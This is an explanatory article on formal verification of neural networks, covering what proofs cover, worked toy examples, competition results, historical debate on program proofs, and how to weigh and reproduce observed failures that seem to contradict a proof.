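# When behavioural failures contradict a formal proof about a neural network

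## What a proof about a neural network claims

Neural network verification is the field of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way. Researchers usually study networks used for safety-critical tasks, such as keeping aircraft apart, reading road signs or predicting power flows in a grid. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that a test checks one specific input. A proof instead covers every input in a region. Yet a network with such a proof can still appear, in testing or in use, to do what the proof ruled out. Explaining this conflict requires knowing what the proof covers, which is often much less than the word "verified" suggests.

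### Properties and verifiers

For the purposes of a proof, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or the distance and heading of another aircraft, and returns another list of numbers. It does this by repeating one step, in which it multiplies by fixed weights, adds fixed constants, and applies a non-linear function to each result. The most common non-linear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each place where the network applies ReLU is called a unit.

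A property is a formal statement that every input in a given set produces an output in a given set. The input set is the precondition and the output condition is the postcondition. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the standard form like this:

for all x in C, h(x) > 0

Here C is the precondition, and h maps the network's output to a single number that is positive exactly when the postcondition holds. Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. For an image that the network classifies correctly, C is the set of all images that differ from it by at most a small amount ε in every pixel, and h is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If h is positive throughout C, no change within that limit can alter the classification. Other properties concern physical quantities. The 45 small ACAS Xu networks, which issue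 turn advisories to aircraft at risk of collision, come with ten properties whose preconditions are ranges for five numbers describing the state of the aircraft.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or to find an input that violates it. In practice, it checks whether any x in C has h(x) ≤ 0. Such an x is a counterexample. Result tables therefore list a proved property as "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, because no counterexample exists, and a violated one as "sat".

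A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Deciding properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a complete verifier may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Under a real time limit, it sometimes stops without an answer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input, two units and one output:

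N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)

The property is that N(x) is at most 1.5 for every x in [0, 1]. In the standard form, this is h(x) ≥ 0, where h(x) = 1.5 − N(x). The sign is ≥ rather than > because N(x) may equal 1.5.

The proof method that needs the least computation uses interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest values each number in the network could take. The input x lies in [0, 1], and so does 1 − x. ReLU changes neither range, since neither contains a negative number. Adding the ranges gives [0, 2] for the output. The upper end is above 1.5, so the calculation does not prove the claim.

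The property is nevertheless true. On [0, 1], neither x nor 1 − x is negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. The output is therefore x + (1 − x) = 1, which satisfies the property with a margin.

Interval bounds missed this because they treat the two units as independent. An output of 2 would need x to be 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second at the same time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a similar case with two inputs between −1 and 1. The sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but intervals give [−4, 4]. The slack compounds with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals in part of a six-layer network, the final bounds moved outward by more than 700, which left them correct but useless.

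One of the two main remedies in verification is to split the precondition and treat each part separately. On [0, 0.5] the first unit is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the output is at most 1.5. The same holds on [0.5, 1] with the units swapped. A single split is therefore enough to prove the property of N with plain intervals. Repeatedly splitting on inputs or on whether a unit is active is called branch and bound, and it makes a verifier complete.

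The other remedy is to bound each unit by straight lines in x instead of by constants, which preserves the relationship between the units. If the input z to a ReLU can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). If we widen the precondition of N to [−0.5, 1.5], either unit may switch off. Both x and 1 − x now range from −0.5 to 1.5, so the first unit is at most 0.75x + 0.375 and the second is at most 0.75(1 − x) + 0.375. The x terms cancel in the sum and leave 1.5, so the property holds on the wider set too. Plain intervals would have given 3. Linear bounds like these are the core of CROWN, which its developers have extended into α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier of recent years.

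All of these calculations replace the network with a simpler abstraction. An abstraction is conservative if it covers everything the original can do. For example, the range [0, 2] is a conservative abstraction of N on [0, 1], because it contains the true output, 1. If every output in a conservative abstraction satisfies the postcondition, so does every output of the network. If some outputs in the abstraction violate it, the network may never produce them, so the result is "unknown". In theory, then, a conservative abstraction can fail to prove a true property but can't prove a false one. The code that implements the mathematics can still have bugs, as Zhou and colleagues stress.

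Proofs commonly fail because the stand-in violates a property that the network satisfies. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call this a false alarm in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that abstraction can make "stupid mistakes" of this sort but that it works well in practice.

An "unknown" also depends on how the network is written down. The function N can also be written as 1 + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1), which gives the same output for every x. On [0, 1] both units are off, and plain intervals return exactly 1 on the first attempt. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction to build test problems with known answers, since the function is constant on the box however large the network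 attached behind it. So an "unknown" is weak evidence that anything is wrong with a network, because it may only mean that the bounds were loose.

### Why an output of 1.8 contradicts nothing

Given the input 1.8, N returns ReLU(1.8) + ReLU(−0.8), which is 1.8. This exceeds the limit of 1.5 but does not contradict the theorem, because the input is outside [0, 1]. The theorem is the conditional claim that if x lies in [0, 1], then N(x) is at most 1.5.

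For every x above 1, N(x) equals x, so the output grows without limit as the input does. The proof does not cover these inputs. A network that returned 1 for every input would have the same property on [0, 1] and could have the same certificate. Only an x between 0 and 1 for which N(x) exceeds 1.5 would contradict the theorem, and the arithmetic above shows that there is none.

A person watching the machine sees an output over the limit in either case, however, and may not know what the input was.

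### From the theorem to safe behaviour

Suppose N sets the power of a heater, x is a temperature reading scaled from 0 to 1, and the heater burns out if its power goes above 1.5. Four other things must also be true for the theorem about N to guarantee that the heater won't burn out.

1. The verifier is right. When it reports the property as proved, the verified network (the file and the arithmetic about which the proof reasons) has no counterexample.
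2. The deployed network, meaning the program that runs in use, matches the verified one, apart from rounding too small to matter.
3. The environment meets the proof's assumptions. Here that means a sensor that only ever delivers readings between 0 and 1.
4. The property captures the requirement, which is what people want from the system in ordinary words: the heater must not burn out.

If all four links hold, the network cannot burn out the heater. So if the network does burn out a real heater, at least one link is broken, but the burnout doesn't show which one, and more than one may be broken.

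If the log records an output of 1.8 but no input, four explanations would fit. The sensor may have drifted and sent 1.8. A technician may have loaded an old file in which the constant 1 was still 1.8, so that the network returns 1.8 for every reading from 0 to 1. The verifier may have examined that same file and passed it because of a bug. Or the designers may always have meant the heater to cope with readings up to 2, and whoever wrote the precondition stopped at 1.

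A copy of the input is enough to tell the bad file from the stray reading. Telling the drifting sensor from the badly drawn precondition depends on what people had agreed beforehand about which readings the heater must handle. No measurement on the network will separate those two, because in both cases a healthy network received 1.8.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The best public measure is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers from different groups on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 instances in all. An instance is one network, one property and a time limit, often of a minute or two. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties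 and found counterexamples to 1,182. A selection of its results gives an idea of the range:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
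| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG16, the largest network in the competition, but left more than a third of the properties open on vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. One reason is that some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel vary, though others let all 150,528 pixel values vary. Another is that transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the transformer benchmark excludes instances that a simple method could already prove. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer properties as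 proved. No other competitor came close, and the benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier, so the first tool's figure of 123 is safer to rely on.

The proposers also adapted some of the networks to suit the verifiers. They kept the vision transformers shallow and narrow, with a simpler form of normalisation than usual, and gave an object detector a much smaller backbone than the original. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties for six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of about 27 gigabytes for bounding a network with a single hidden layer and roughly a billion weights, which themselves take up about four gigabytes.

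Nothing comparable exists for large language models, and the competition's benchmarks don't include any. The closest benchmark is safeNLP, whose properties concern a classifier with 4,000 parameters. The classifier sorts sentences after a language model has converted each one into a list of 30 numbers, so the proof covers the classifier but not the language model.

Research on verifying transformers that process text is progressing, but Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as "still at a very early stage". They ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten models, all small sentiment classifiers or versions of TinyBERT, a compact language encoder. Each task checked whether the predicted sentiment stays the same when the numbers representing chosen words shift slightly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses GPT-2, a generative language model with 124 million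 parameters, but certifies only facts about attention (the mechanism that weighs one word against another) in the model's first two layers. In the second layer, with inputs allowed to move by 0.001, its method certified 47.9 per cent of one type of query, compared with 0.2 per cent for CROWN. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes the part of GPT-2 that performs one task and replaces pieces of it with short programs that a solver can check, so its guarantees apply to the rebuilt part. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) is theoretical, and argues that formal guarantees are needed because models that score well on benchmarks still fail. Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint by Duong, Le and Nguyen that works towards an abstraction for large GPT models.

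Large language models are hard to verify partly because of their size, but also because the precondition is hard to specify. A vocabulary of 32,000 word-pieces allows about 10⁹⁰ different sequences of twenty, too many to check one by one, and a small shift in the numbers that represent a word is a poor model of a person rephrasing a request. The postcondition may be even harder to specify. "The score for this class is the highest" translates directly into an inequality, but there is no agreed formula for "the answer contains no harmful advice". When a developer claims a formal proof about a large language model, the first things to ask for are the precondition and the component the proof covers.

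## How much weight a proof and an observed failure each carry

A proof about a neural network and a report that the network failed usually bear on different claims. People who dismiss the report on the grounds that the proof rules the failure out, or dismiss the proof because the failure happened, are assuming that both bear on the same claim.

### A theorem and a claim about a machine

If the heater burns out, the failure refutes the claim that it won't, but it can't refute the theorem about the toy network N, because the theorem is about a mathematical function and not a physical object.

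A valid theorem can even help show that a test log is wrong. Suppose that a test harness, the program that feeds inputs to the network and records the results, logs an input of 0.9 and an output of 1.8. Calculating by hand gives N(0.9) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the log can't be correct. The cause might be a scaling error. For example, if the sensor reports 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, the harness might log the input as 90/100 = 0.9 but pass 90/50 = 1.8 to the network, which correctly returns 1.8.

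That argument works because anyone can check the proof for N in a few lines. For a real network, nobody reads the proof. The engineer has a verifier's verdict that the property is proved ("unsat"), which may not rest on a valid proof. An observation can therefore refute the verdict, even though it can't refute a valid theorem. If someone finds a counterexample and confirms it in the verified network's own arithmetic, the property is false and the verifier made a mistake, however many subproblems it solved.

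### The older debate about proved programs

Computer scientists argued over the same question for ordinary software decades ago. In 1977 Donald Knuth ended a memo about a data structure by warning readers to look out for bugs, since he had "only proved it correct, not tried it" (as quoted in CAUSEweb's *Quote*). The remark is accurate, though people usually repeat it as a joke. A proof on paper concerns the algorithm as its author understood it, while running the code also tests the typing, the compiler and the machine. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022), which refutes a supposedly proven privacy guarantee, opens with Knuth's remark.

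De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked the idea of proving programs correct. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof because others read, restate, generalise and use it, and find mistakes in the process. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Nobody, they argued, will give the proof of a program that kind of attention, because it is long, shallow and dull.

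De Millo and colleagues describe a dispute that resembles one over a neural network certificate. An American team and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an object from topology. Both proofs relied on long calculations, and when the teams exchanged them, neither could find an error in the other's. A third team then produced another proof, which agreed with the American result, and the Japanese team withdrew to reconsider. De Millo and colleagues concluded that "proofs consisting entirely of calculations are not necessarily correct". The warning applies to a verifier's proof, which consists entirely of calculations. But a dispute about a neural network is often easier to settle, because checking a proposed counterexample takes a single run of the network.

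Two of their other objections would hold even if people enjoyed reading verifications. First, requirements are informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no proof covers. Second, a proof that a program matches its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails during development, engineers change either the program or the specification in light of the other, and each repair makes the two less independent.

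De Millo and colleagues imagined a verifier that works perfectly and prints "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the program is provably correct, but not "within what limits it will work" or what happens outside them. We don't learn these things from the proof about N either. They also feared that designers who trust a proof will remove safeguards, so that any failure is massive and uncontrolled. They called this the Titanic effect. Their example was the programming language Euclid, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

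*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* wrongly predicted that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for any real program. Verifiers now routinely return that result for neural networks, although most of the properties they prove are far narrower than what a user would mean by "it works". Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the paper at the time, judges it fairly in his note on that reply, *Letter to the Editor*. He credits the paper with excellent observations but wrong conclusions, and complains that it compared sensible engineering with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

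The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical system of causes and effects, so he held that a completely reliable guarantee of its performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, denied that the field had ever promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and called the article irresponsible and dangerous. Fetzer replied in print that absolute verification is conclusive but can't be applied to physical systems, while relative verification can be applied to them but is never conclusive.

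The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the letters and noted that Fetzer's more thoughtful critics had given up certainty too. Bevier, Smith and Young wanted highly accurate predictions about running programs. Dobson and Randell wrote that the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly can "never be proven, only falsified", and that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error can't occur. Barwise called the underlying mistake, confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, the "Fallacy of Identification". A theorem about the model applies to the machine to the extent that the model fits, and evidence for the fit is nearly always empirical.

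A proof about a neural network rules out one class of explanations for a failure, provided that the verifier was right. How much the proof adds to confidence in the machine depends on how well the assumptions about the computer, its surroundings and its users hold. Barwise thought that models of computers were good by the standards of applied mathematics, but that models of the surroundings and the users were not. He wrote that many faults in released software come from situations that nobody anticipated rather than from programming errors.

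A misquotation in Barwise's article illustrates the point. To show what verification had promised, he quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare's claim that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that the quotation had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that restoring them would not remove the ambiguity, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

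Fetzer's claim of impossibility is also too strong if taken literally. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refuted it with a specification that is true whatever the program does, so a one-step proof shows that every real program on real hardware satisfies it. Such a proof is useless to anyone who has to rely on the program. The weight of a proof therefore depends on how much the property requires of the program, as well as on whether the proof is correct.

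### Where the bugs lay in verified systems

Participants in the debate of the 1970s and 1980s had few large verified programs to examine. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are implementations of distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, and all three came with computer-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to clients or invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to give.

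Jones (2017) posted a paper's abstract to a mailing list on system safety, under the subject *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Faria (2017) replied that the abstract alone might mislead people, and quoted a passage from the body of the paper. The bugs were where verified components met other components: in the specification, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which is the code that connects the verified part to its surroundings. The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, but found none there.

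When weighing a proof against a failure, it is more useful to know where the bugs were than how many there were. The sixteen bugs don't give a failure rate, because the researchers went looking for them and chose only three systems. The proofs evidently held for the parts they covered, and the failures came from assumptions that nobody had proved. Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* list the unproved parts that such a system relies on, including the operating system that sends its packets, the verification tools and the specification. A specification can guarantee too little or too much, for example about whether the system carries out a repeated request once or twice.

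These places correspond closely to the links in the neural network case. A faulty specification is a property that misses the requirement, a faulty tool can be an incorrect verifier, and a faulty shim can make the deployed program differ from the verified one or pass it inputs that the proof excluded. The analogy is limited because the proofs of those three systems concerned protocols that people had designed and understood, while nobody designs a neural network's weights by hand, and its verifier has to reason about large sets of numbers that a reader can't interpret.

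Proving the design but not the code gives weaker protection. Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, has a formal specification and a detailed guide for implementers. Yet Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* reports implementations that violate the protocol's main invariant, a condition that should always hold. Antithesis sells software testing and has an interest in the result, but the finding is what one would expect if a proof about a design protects code only as far as the code follows the design.

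### When the failure report is wrong

A failure report shouldn't outweigh a proof by default, because test reports are often wrong too. If someone has labelled a photograph of an 80 km/h sign as 30, the test harness counts a failure when the network correctly reads 80. Harnesses also have bugs, like the wrong divisor in the heater test. A report may also describe a run that no one can repeat because the log lacks the input or the software version. Without the input, nobody can tell whether the theorem's precondition held, so the report can't count against the theorem.

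Nor does a long record of successful tests outrank a proof, because a network can fail on a set of inputs so small that random tests are likely to miss it. To see this, add three units to the toy network:

S(x) = 1,000,000 × [ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.400001) + ReLU(x − 0.400002)]

S is zero almost everywhere, but it rises to 1 at x = 0.400001 and returns to zero by x = 0.400002. The new network, N + S, returns 1 for nearly every input in [0, 1], but exceeds the limit of 1.5 on an interval one millionth wide. If a million test inputs are drawn at random from [0, 1], there is a 37% chance that they all miss that interval. A complete verifier finds the violation quickly, because the points where the three units switch divide [0, 1] into only four pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its highest value must be at an endpoint of one of them, and there are only five endpoints to check.

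If a million random tests find no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million, as long as inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day, so a rate of three in a million would still allow two or three failures a day.

However, tests can cover things that the proof doesn't. A trial of the real heater with its real sensor checks the deployed file, the hardware, the wiring and the range of readings all at once. If the proof is sound, a million more tests of the same property, run on the verified file on a developer's computer, would add almost nothing, but a few hundred trials of the whole heater could add a lot because they provide evidence about assumptions that the proof doesn't test.

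### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real system. It helps to split the first of the four links, that the verifier is right, into its mathematics and its software. That makes five links, and a link counts as broken only if its fault matters for the property in question. Suppose that before any failure report the five links hold with probability 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.95. If they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

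0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85

so the chain is broken with a probability of about 15%. No single link is worse than 95% reliable, yet the guarantee as a whole has a bit less than a one-in-six chance of being void.

Now suppose that a failure report arrives during a year of trials with a probability of 30% if the chain is broken, and 1% if it is intact. The 30% allows for faults that happen not to show up within the year. The 1% covers mislabelled data and broken harnesses. After one report, the probability that the chain is broken is

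(0.30 × 0.15) / (0.30 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 0.85) ≈ 0.84

An unchecked report thus raises the probability from 15% to 84%. The remaining 16% chance of a false alarm is too high to ignore before recalling a product.

The next step is to replay the failure from the recorded input under controlled conditions. Suppose this cuts the probability of a false alarm from 1% to 0.01% and still reproduces every genuine failure. The same calculation then gives about 99.8%. The proof and the original observation haven't changed, so the whole gain comes from checking the report.

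The table gives the probability that each link is broken at each stage, assuming a report is equally likely whichever link has broken.

| Link | Before any report | After one report | After a successful replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's mathematics | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Verifier's software | 2% | 11% | 13% |
| Deployed network matches the verified one | 3% | 17% | 20% |
| Environment meets the assumptions | 5% | 28% | 33% |
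| Property captures the requirement | 5% | 28% | 33% |
| At least one link | 15% | 84% | 99.8% |

The columns add up to more than the last row because several links can be broken at once. After the replay, the system has almost certainly failed to do what its makers promised, but the theorem is probably still true. The chance that the verifier's verdict is false, meaning that one of the first two links is broken, is only about 20%.

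The result depends heavily on the quality of the testing. If the harness raised a false alarm 10% of the time, one unchecked report would leave the probability of a broken chain at only 35%. An engineer who knows the harness well can justifiably give its reports more weight than an outsider would.

It would be a mistake to close a report just because the failure did not replay. If only half of genuine failures could be reproduced, for instance because some depend on timing, a reported failure that did not replay would still have about a 73% probability of being genuine.

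A year without a failure report is weak evidence by comparison. It lowers the probability of a broken chain only from 15% to 11%, because a broken chain would go unreported 70% of the time anyway. The Titanic effect can make this evidence even weaker. If engineers trust the proof so much that they remove the logging and alarms, the chance of hearing about a real fault might drop from 30% to 3%. A year without a report would then leave the probability of a broken chain at almost 15%.

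### When the links depend on each other

The weakest assumption in the example is that the errors are independent. A rushed team that specifies the wrong property is more likely to have also deployed the wrong file, and the same misunderstanding of the sensor can make both the property and the environment model wrong.

With the five individual fault probabilities fixed, the chance of a broken chain can range from 5%, the largest of the five, if faults overlap as much as possible, to 16%, their sum, if faults never occur together. The 15% calculated by assuming independence is therefore near the pessimistic end. Dependence matters a good deal after one unchecked report, which raises the chance to about 61% when starting from 5%, compared with 84% when starting from 15%. After a successful replay, the chance is about 99.4% even when starting from 5%.

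Dependence between faults also affects the search for a cause. Suppose investigators find a wrong precondition. If the links are independent, there is about an 11% chance that something else is broken too. If the faults overlap as much as possible, the environment model is certainly wrong as well, and there is a 60% chance that the deployed file is wrong. A team that has found one lapse should therefore keep checking the remaining links, even if that lapse is enough to explain the failure.

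Dependence between the proof and the tests is harder to see because the results don't reveal it. Suppose the same engineer wrote the heater's precondition and its test plan, believing that readings stop at 1. The proof covers [0, 1] and the tests sample the same range. They agree, but neither checks the reading of 1.8 that the heater will sometimes receive. The objection of De Millo and colleagues about independent derivation applies here. Agreement between a proof and a test record carries the most weight when different people worked out, from the requirement itself, what the system has to do.

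## Reproducing the failure and choosing where to look first

Anyone investigating a conflict between a proof and a failure should first copy the evidence, because ordinary operation destroys it. A restart clears the memory that held the input, and an automatic update replaces a library. Within an hour, a server's load may drop from thirty simultaneous requests to three.

### What to save

| Evidence | What to copy | What goes wrong without it |
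|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact bits that reached the network, and the raw sensor data or image | A rounded copy may not reproduce the failure |
| Model file | The file from the device, and its hash | Nobody can tell whether the verified file was running |
| Preprocessing | The code and settings that scale, crop or reorder the raw data | The replay feeds the network a different input |
| Libraries | Versions of the runtime, the drivers and the mathematics libraries | An update can change the output of the same file |
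| Hardware | Model and number of processors and accelerators | Another processor may add numbers in another order |
| Batch | How many inputs ran together, and the other inputs if possible | The same input can give a different output in a batch of another size |
| Random seeds | Every seed and every setting that controls random choices | A network with random steps takes another path |
| Output | All the raw scores as well as the final decision | Small changes stay hidden |
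| Proof | The property file, and the verifier's version, settings and log | Investigators end up arguing about a property that nobody proved |

The exact bits matter because some failures occur on very few inputs. The network N + S exceeds its limit of 1.5 only for readings between 0.4000005 and 0.4000015, a range that contains 34 single-precision numbers (the 32-bit format most neural networks use). A log with four decimal places would record all 34 as 0.4000. At that reading N + S returns 1, so replaying the logged value would miss the failure. Nine significant digits are always enough to recover a single-precision number, and seventeen are enough for double precision.

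A hash is a short value computed from the bytes of a file. If the file on the heater and the file named in the certificate have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical, which rules out the old file with 1.8 in place of 1. Different hashes don't prove that the networks differ, because changing a date or label inside the file changes the hash but not the network.

Retraining from the same recipe can produce a different network, so it can't replace the saved model file. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial parameters led to a vastly different final model. Raw scores are also worth saving because, as the same paper notes, the probabilities a language model assigns to words can vary between runs even when the text does not. That observation is based on earlier measurements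 in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which covered several batch sizes on four types of accelerator from NVIDIA and Huawei.

### Replaying the failure

The first replay should repeat the failing run exactly, with the same device, file, libraries and batch. The reference execution, which is a run in a fixed, recorded software environment, should come after that. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a language model whose training outsiders can audit, distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A computation is deterministic if one machine returns the same result every time, and bitwise reproducible if different kinds of hardware also return that result, bit for bit. A deterministic failure may therefore repeat every time on the original device but never appear on an investigator's laptop.

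Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum, and the people who train and verify a network don't choose that order. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains that the runtime inspects the processor and selects a version of each operation to suit it. NVIDIA's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural network operations, does not guarantee identical bits across generations of its chips. The INT8 paper also cites measurements in which a new version of cuDNN, or of CUDA, the software layer beneath it, was enough to change a network's accuracy on the same hardware.

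Batch size is easy to overlook because engineers think of each input as a separate run. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls it the most common source of numerical noise in language models. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so a fixed random seed doesn't guarantee identical output. When the researchers sent OpenAI's service thousands of requests with fixed seeds, the answers diverged rarely, and mostly at a small number of positions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies the number of accelerators sharing a model as another cause. It reports that outputs can diverge significantly even when the model always picks the most probable next word.

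These studies concern language models and image generators, which are far larger than most networks with proofs, but the problem also occurs on verification benchmarks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report counterexamples that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They had not noticed this in earlier years of the competition.

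Engineers can remove much of the variation if they control the whole system. According to *DiFR* (2025), some versions of the basic operations give results that don't depend on the batch, and a single rerun should match exactly when the model, software and device are all fixed. When providers use different software or chips, a comparison has to allow for harmless differences. However, batch-independent operations may add numbers in a different order from the run that failed, so a replay that uses them without failing doesn't rule out a fault in the original run.

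If the failure doesn't return, the investigator should vary one thing at a time, starting with the batch size, then the machine and the library version. Finding that a failure appears in batches of 32 but never in a batch of one narrows down the cause considerably. If the failure comes and goes with nothing changed, the only option is to replay the run many times and count the failures. For a fault that occurs in one run in a hundred, about 300 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

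A failure that never recurs can still be informative. An investigator can check whether the saved input satisfied the precondition, and can use that input and the network file to work out what the verified network should have returned, all without the machine that failed.

### Shrinking the case

Once the failure repeats, the next step is to find a smaller change that still causes it. For an image, the tester restores half of the altered pixels to their original values and runs the network again. If the failure persists, those alterations weren't needed and the pixels can stay restored. If it disappears, at least some of them matter. A small colour image from the CIFAR datasets consists of 3,072 numbers, so if a single altered number is responsible, twelve replays will find it. Failures that need several changes together take longer to isolate. For a controller, the equivalent is to cut steps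 from the start of the recording and restart from a later state.

Every smaller case has to violate the same postcondition as the original, and its input has to satisfy the precondition if the original input did. Without this check, shrinking the case can replace a rare fault with a common and uninteresting one. The original recording should stay unchanged in case that happens.

### Four questions in order

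The answers to four questions show which link to examine first.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the input inside the precondition? | The theorem doesn't apply. Either the environment sent something it shouldn't have, or the precondition is too narrow | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Did the output violate the written postcondition? | The property is not the requirement | Go to question 3 |
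| 3. Does the verified file violate it on the same input, in exact or high-precision arithmetic? | The deployed network differs from the verified one | The "proof" is invalid |
| 4. If the proof is closed-loop, did every recorded step obey the environment model? | The environment broke an assumption. Start from the first step that did so | The fault lies in the network, the property or the proof |

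Four cases from the heater illustrate the first three questions. The certificate is for N in the first three cases and for N + S in the fourth. In all four, the property is that the output is at most 1.5 for readings in [0, 1].

| Complaint | Input | Output in use | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heater burned out | 1.8 | 1.8 | No | | |
| The heater doesn't turn down in a warm room | 0.9 | 1 | Yes | No | |
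| The heater burned out | 0.5 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes | No: the verified file returns 1 |
| The heater burned out | 0.400001 | about 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes: the verified file also returns about 2 |

The order matters most in the first case. The verified file also returns 1.8, so someone who started with question 3 would conclude that the proof was invalid and spend weeks looking for a bug in a verifier that had worked correctly.

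The comparison in question 1 has to be exact. The single-precision number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so an input that a log prints as 0.1 lies outside a precondition of x ≤ 0.1. The verifier may have rounded the bound in the same way when it read the property, in which case its proof covers a slightly wider range of inputs than the file states. The verifier's log should show whether it did.

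In the second case, N is constant on [0, 1], so the heater runs at the same power in a cold room and a warm one. N satisfies the property but is useless as a thermostat. Conversely, Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) point out that an image can be a counterexample to the written property even though an expert in the field would not regard it as a genuine failure.

The property is also easy to read backwards. The competition's files describe the counterexample, not the desired behaviour, so an upper limit of 1.5 on an output is written as a search for an output above 1.5. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the format had no standard parser and each team wrote its own, so the tools accepted subtly different syntax. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

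Question 3 concerns the numbers stored in the verified file, which may differ from the design. For example, storing the three constants of S in single precision lowers its peak from 1 to about 0.98. The stored numbers are exact binary fractions, and a ReLU network only multiplies, adds and compares, so a program can compute its output as a fraction without rounding. The fractions get long in a deep network, but the program only needs to run on one input. If the network uses functions such as the exponential, exact fractions are not possible, but the investigator can work to fifty digits and bound the remaining error.

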